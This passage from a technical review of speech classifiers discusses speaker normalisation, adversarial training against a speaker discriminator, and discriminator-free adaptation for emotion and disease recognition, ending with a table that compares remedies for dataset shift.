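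An emotion classifier trained on JTES can similarly learn the labels from the sentences without using the tone. Recording each sentence in every emotion would prevent this, even with fewer recordings in total, but adding more speakers reading the same 200 sentences would not. A classifier also needs practice with varied wording to handle new sentences, and the twelve sentences in CREMA-D provide little. A corpus meant for this purpose therefore needs many sentences, each spoken in every emotion.

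### Normalising by speaker

Speaker normalisation removes what is constant about a voice before the classifier sees the features. The developer collects several recordings of each person, computes the average $\boldsymbol{\mu}_s$ and standard deviation $\boldsymbol{\sigma}_s$ of every feature for speaker $s$, and replaces each feature vector $\mathbf{x}$ with

$$\mathbf{x}' = \frac{\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu}_s}{\boldsymbol{\sigma}_s} .$$

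The classifier trains on the normalised features, and each new speaker's features are normalised in the same way before classification. If one person's pitch averages 120 Hz with a standard deviation of 20 Hz, and another's averages 220 Hz with a standard deviation of 35 Hz, then 160 Hz from the first and 290 Hz from the second both become 2. This value shows the classifier only that the pitch is unusually high for that person. Re-centring, used in the earlier example, is the same procedure without dividing by the standard deviation.

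No labels are necessary, but a usable average takes more than a handful of recordings. In the example with one score, neutral and angry recordings have means of −1 and +1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 within each class. The scores of one person therefore vary with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1+0.25}\approx 1.12$, and the average of $n$ randomly chosen recordings is typically off by

$$\frac{1.12}{\sqrt{n}} .$$

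With five recordings, normalisation typically introduces an offset of 0.5. This is as large as the offset that raised the error from 2.3% to 8% in the example, so a speaker with an ordinary voice would be better off without normalisation. With 20 recordings the typical offset is 0.25, which corresponds to an error of about 3.7%.

Evidence that correcting for speaker differences improves emotion classifiers is mixed. The wav2vec 2.0 classifier that Baah-Mensah and Owusu cite scored 8.6 points higher on new RAVDESS speakers with normalisation by speaker, but RAVDESS is ideal for this method because it has 60 balanced recordings of every actor. Mariooryad and Busso's speaker correction brought no significant improvement on IEMOCAP.

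### Training against a speaker classifier

Adversarial training is meant to remove information about the speaker from the encoder's representation of speech, so that the system needs no recordings of new speakers in advance. The developer trains the encoder and the classifier together with a discriminator, a second classifier that predicts the speaker from the representation. The encoder is trained to raise the classifier's accuracy and lower the discriminator's.

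Kaloga and Kodrasi describe the usual method, gradient reversal, for two domains, such as two corpora. With speakers as the domains, it works as follows. The encoder turns a recording into a representation. The classifier uses it to predict the label, which gives the loss $L_{\mathrm{cls}}$, and the discriminator uses it to predict the speaker, which gives the loss $L_{\mathrm{spk}}$. Training then computes how each loss would change with each weight. The classifier and the discriminator each adjust their own weights to lower their own loss, as usual. On the way from the discriminator back to the encoder, an extra step multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$. With learning rate $\eta$, the encoder's weights $\theta_f$ therefore change according to

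$$\theta_f \leftarrow \theta_f - \eta\left(\frac{\partial L_{\mathrm{cls}}}{\partial \theta_f} - \lambda\,\frac{\partial L_{\mathrm{spk}}}{\partial \theta_f}\right).$$

The minus sign before $\lambda$ trains the encoder to increase the discriminator's loss. Developers usually raise $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 during training, because an untrained discriminator's gradients are mostly noise.

Suppose that raising one encoder weight makes pitch more prominent. Per unit of increase, this lowers the label loss by 0.3 and the speaker loss by 0.2, because pitch helps predict both the emotion and the speaker. The encoder's objective, $L_{\mathrm{cls}}-\lambda L_{\mathrm{spk}}$, then changes by $-0.3+0.2\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$ it falls by 0.1, so training still makes pitch more prominent, but more slowly than it would without the speaker term. At $\lambda = 2$ it rises by 0.1, so training suppresses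 pitch and the encoder loses a cue for the emotion.

A representation may still contain speaker information when the discriminator performs at chance, because the discriminator may be too weak or may have lagged behind the encoder during training. Training a fresh probe on the finished representation is a better check. In most of the depression models, speakers remained easy to identify even after adversarial training. When the method does work, it removes only the differences among the training speakers. A new voice may differ from theirs in some other direction, which the encoder was not trained to remove.

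### Adapting without a discriminator

Training a discriminator against an encoder can be unstable. Kaloga and Kodrasi tested a variant from image classification that has no discriminator. It needs labelled recordings from the old conditions and unlabelled ones from the new, and uses the emotion classifier itself to measure how much the two sets differ.

The measure is the nuclear norm of the classifier's predictions, the sum of the singular values of a matrix with one row per recording and one column per label. Take four recordings and two labels. If the classifier confidently assigns two recordings to each label, the nuclear norm is 2.83. If it confidently assigns all four to the same label, the norm is 2, and if it gives every label a probability of 50%, the norm is 1.41. The norm is thus high for predictions that are confident and varied. With $\mathbf{P}_{\mathrm{old}}$ and $\mathbf{P}_{\mathrm{new}}$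 as the prediction matrices for two batches of $B$ recordings, the difference is

$$D = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{P}_{\mathrm{old}}\rVert_{*}-\lVert \mathbf{P}_{\mathrm{new}}\rVert_{*}}{B} .$$

Gradient reversal is again used to train the classifier to increase $D$ and the encoder to reduce it. Both are also trained to predict the labels of the old recordings. Reducing $D$ pushes the predictions for new recordings to become as confident and varied as those for the old ones.

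The researchers compared this variant with two methods that use a discriminator, one of which also gives the discriminator the classifier's predictions. All three kept the speech encoder frozen and trained a small network on top. The table gives the average score without adaptation and the average change in points. The scores are recall (UAR) for emotion and accuracy for Parkinson's disease.

| Shift | No adaptation | Discriminator | Discriminator with predictions | No discriminator |
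|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between English emotion corpora (6 pairs) | 43.4% | −0.1 | +2.1 | +7.3 |
| Between emotion corpora in four languages (12 pairs) | 42.5% | −8.2 | −0.2 | +5.0 |
| Noise, emotion (7 corpora) | 50.8% | −1.2 | +2.0 | +4.0 |
| Noise, Parkinson's disease | 62.1% | +10.2 | +10.7 | +14.6 |

The new variant had the best average in every row. Its advantage over the plain discriminator was statistically significant in every setting except emotion in noise. But individual results varied widely. The new variant gained 16.7 points from IEMOCAP to CREMA-D but lost 7.9 from CREMA-D to an Italian corpus. It reduced recall for four of the 12 language pairs, while the plain discriminator reduced it for ten, by as much as 25.6 points. Without labelled recordings from the new conditions, a developer could not directly tell whether adaptation had helped.

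Some of the small gains may be close to the maximum possible. The variant gained 1.2 points when adapting from IEMOCAP to a podcast corpus and lost 0.3 when adapting from CREMA-D, but even a classifier trained on the podcast corpus itself reached only 37.4%, slightly less than the unadapted classifiers trained on the other two corpora.

The results do not show how well adversarial training handles new speakers. The test speakers were always new, but the methods were designed to remove differences between corpora, languages or noise levels. Encouraging varied predictions could also do harm when the data come from a single new speaker. If that person sounds neutral in nearly every recording, nearly every prediction should be neutral, but the method would encourage the classifier to find other emotions.

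### When removing the voice removes the label

Removing speaker information removes the label as well when each speaker has only one label. Suppose a feature in the depression data is the sum of a person's ordinary voice $v_s$, an effect of depression $d_s$ and variation $e$ between recordings. All recordings of that person share the same $v_s$ and $d_s$, so subtracting the person's average gives

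$$(v_s+d_s+e)-(v_s+d_s+\bar e) = e-\bar e .$$

Removing the characteristics of a speaker's voice also removes the effect of depression on it. It would also remove a regional accent. Keeping the effect of depression would require a baseline from when the person was not depressed.

Adversarial training meets the same limit. Let $I(\mathbf{r};y)$ be the information that the representation carries about the label, and $I(\mathbf{r};s)$ the information about the speaker. If each speaker has one label, knowing the speaker settles the label, so

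$$I(\mathbf{r};y) \le I(\mathbf{r};s) .$$

A representation that carries no information about the speaker therefore carries none about depression either. A moderate $\lambda$ might still let the representation keep the diagnosis. With 38 speakers, half of them depressed, knowing only the diagnosis would narrow the discriminator's choice to 19 people and raise its accuracy from 2.6% to 5.3%. A better remedy is to give the discriminator the true diagnosis during training. A representation that reveals only the diagnosis then doesn't help it identify the speaker, so training doesn't push the encoder to remove that information.

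If every speaker performs every emotion equally often, as the RAVDESS actors nearly do, the label and the speaker are statistically independent, and an encoder can in principle discard information about the speaker and keep information about the emotion. This is difficult because the same measurements carry both. In Mariooryad and Busso's analysis, pitch depended far more on the speaker than on the emotion. An encoder given one recording at a time often cannot distinguish a naturally high voice from one raised by emotion. The surest way to hide the speaker is to discard pitch, but that also removes the information pitch carries about emotion.

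For emotion recognition, giving the classifier more information about the speaker may work better than removing it. Ihori and colleagues' model recognised new speakers' emotions more accurately when it received examples of each speaker expressing other emotions. Removing speaker information makes most sense when it is irrelevant to the task, as in phone recognition, or when the classifier could use it as a shortcut, as in identifying synthesisers that each use a different voice.

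### Remedies compared

| Remedy | Shift it addresses | Evidence | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise and distortion | Recording conditions | RawBoost cut average error from 4.50% to 3.88% for Lopez and colleagues; mixed results in ShiftySpeech | Adds no speakers or sentences; can hurt in some conditions |
| Changes to pitch, speed and resonances | Some differences between voices | At most 0.34 points in the main comparison by Riaz and colleagues | Does not imitate personal expression; may hide emotional cues |
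| Voice conversion | New timbres | No controlled test of new speakers described here | Keeps most of the original delivery; turns real speech into fake speech |
| Synthetic speech | New wording | Raised AudioGuard's text accuracy from 90.2% to 93.6% | Mostly clear speech in few styles |
| More training speakers | New speakers | Large gains from one to four in ShiftySpeech, little clear gain after that | One detector family with a pretrained encoder; at most ten speakers |
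| More synthesisers | New synthesisers | Steady gains by year in ShiftySpeech | One well-chosen vocoder did better |
| Every sentence under every label | New sentences, where wording is a shortcut | Fixed sentences restored emotion accuracy for Tonmoy | Tested mainly on other acted speech with fixed sentences |
| A few labelled examples | New kinds of fakes | Up to 32% lower error for Garg and colleagues | Someone must first find and label examples |
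| Speaker normalisation | Constant differences between voices | 8.6 points higher accuracy on new RAVDESS speakers; no significant gain on IEMOCAP | Needs many balanced recordings; erases labels that never change within a person |
| Adversarial training with a discriminator | Speakers, corpora or noise | Often no gain or a loss for emotion; gains for Parkinson's disease in noise | Unstable; can remove the label |
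| Adaptation without a discriminator | Corpora, languages and noise | Average gains of 4.0 to 14.6 points for Kaloga and Kodrasi | Needs unlabelled speech from the new conditions; untested with individual speakers as domains |
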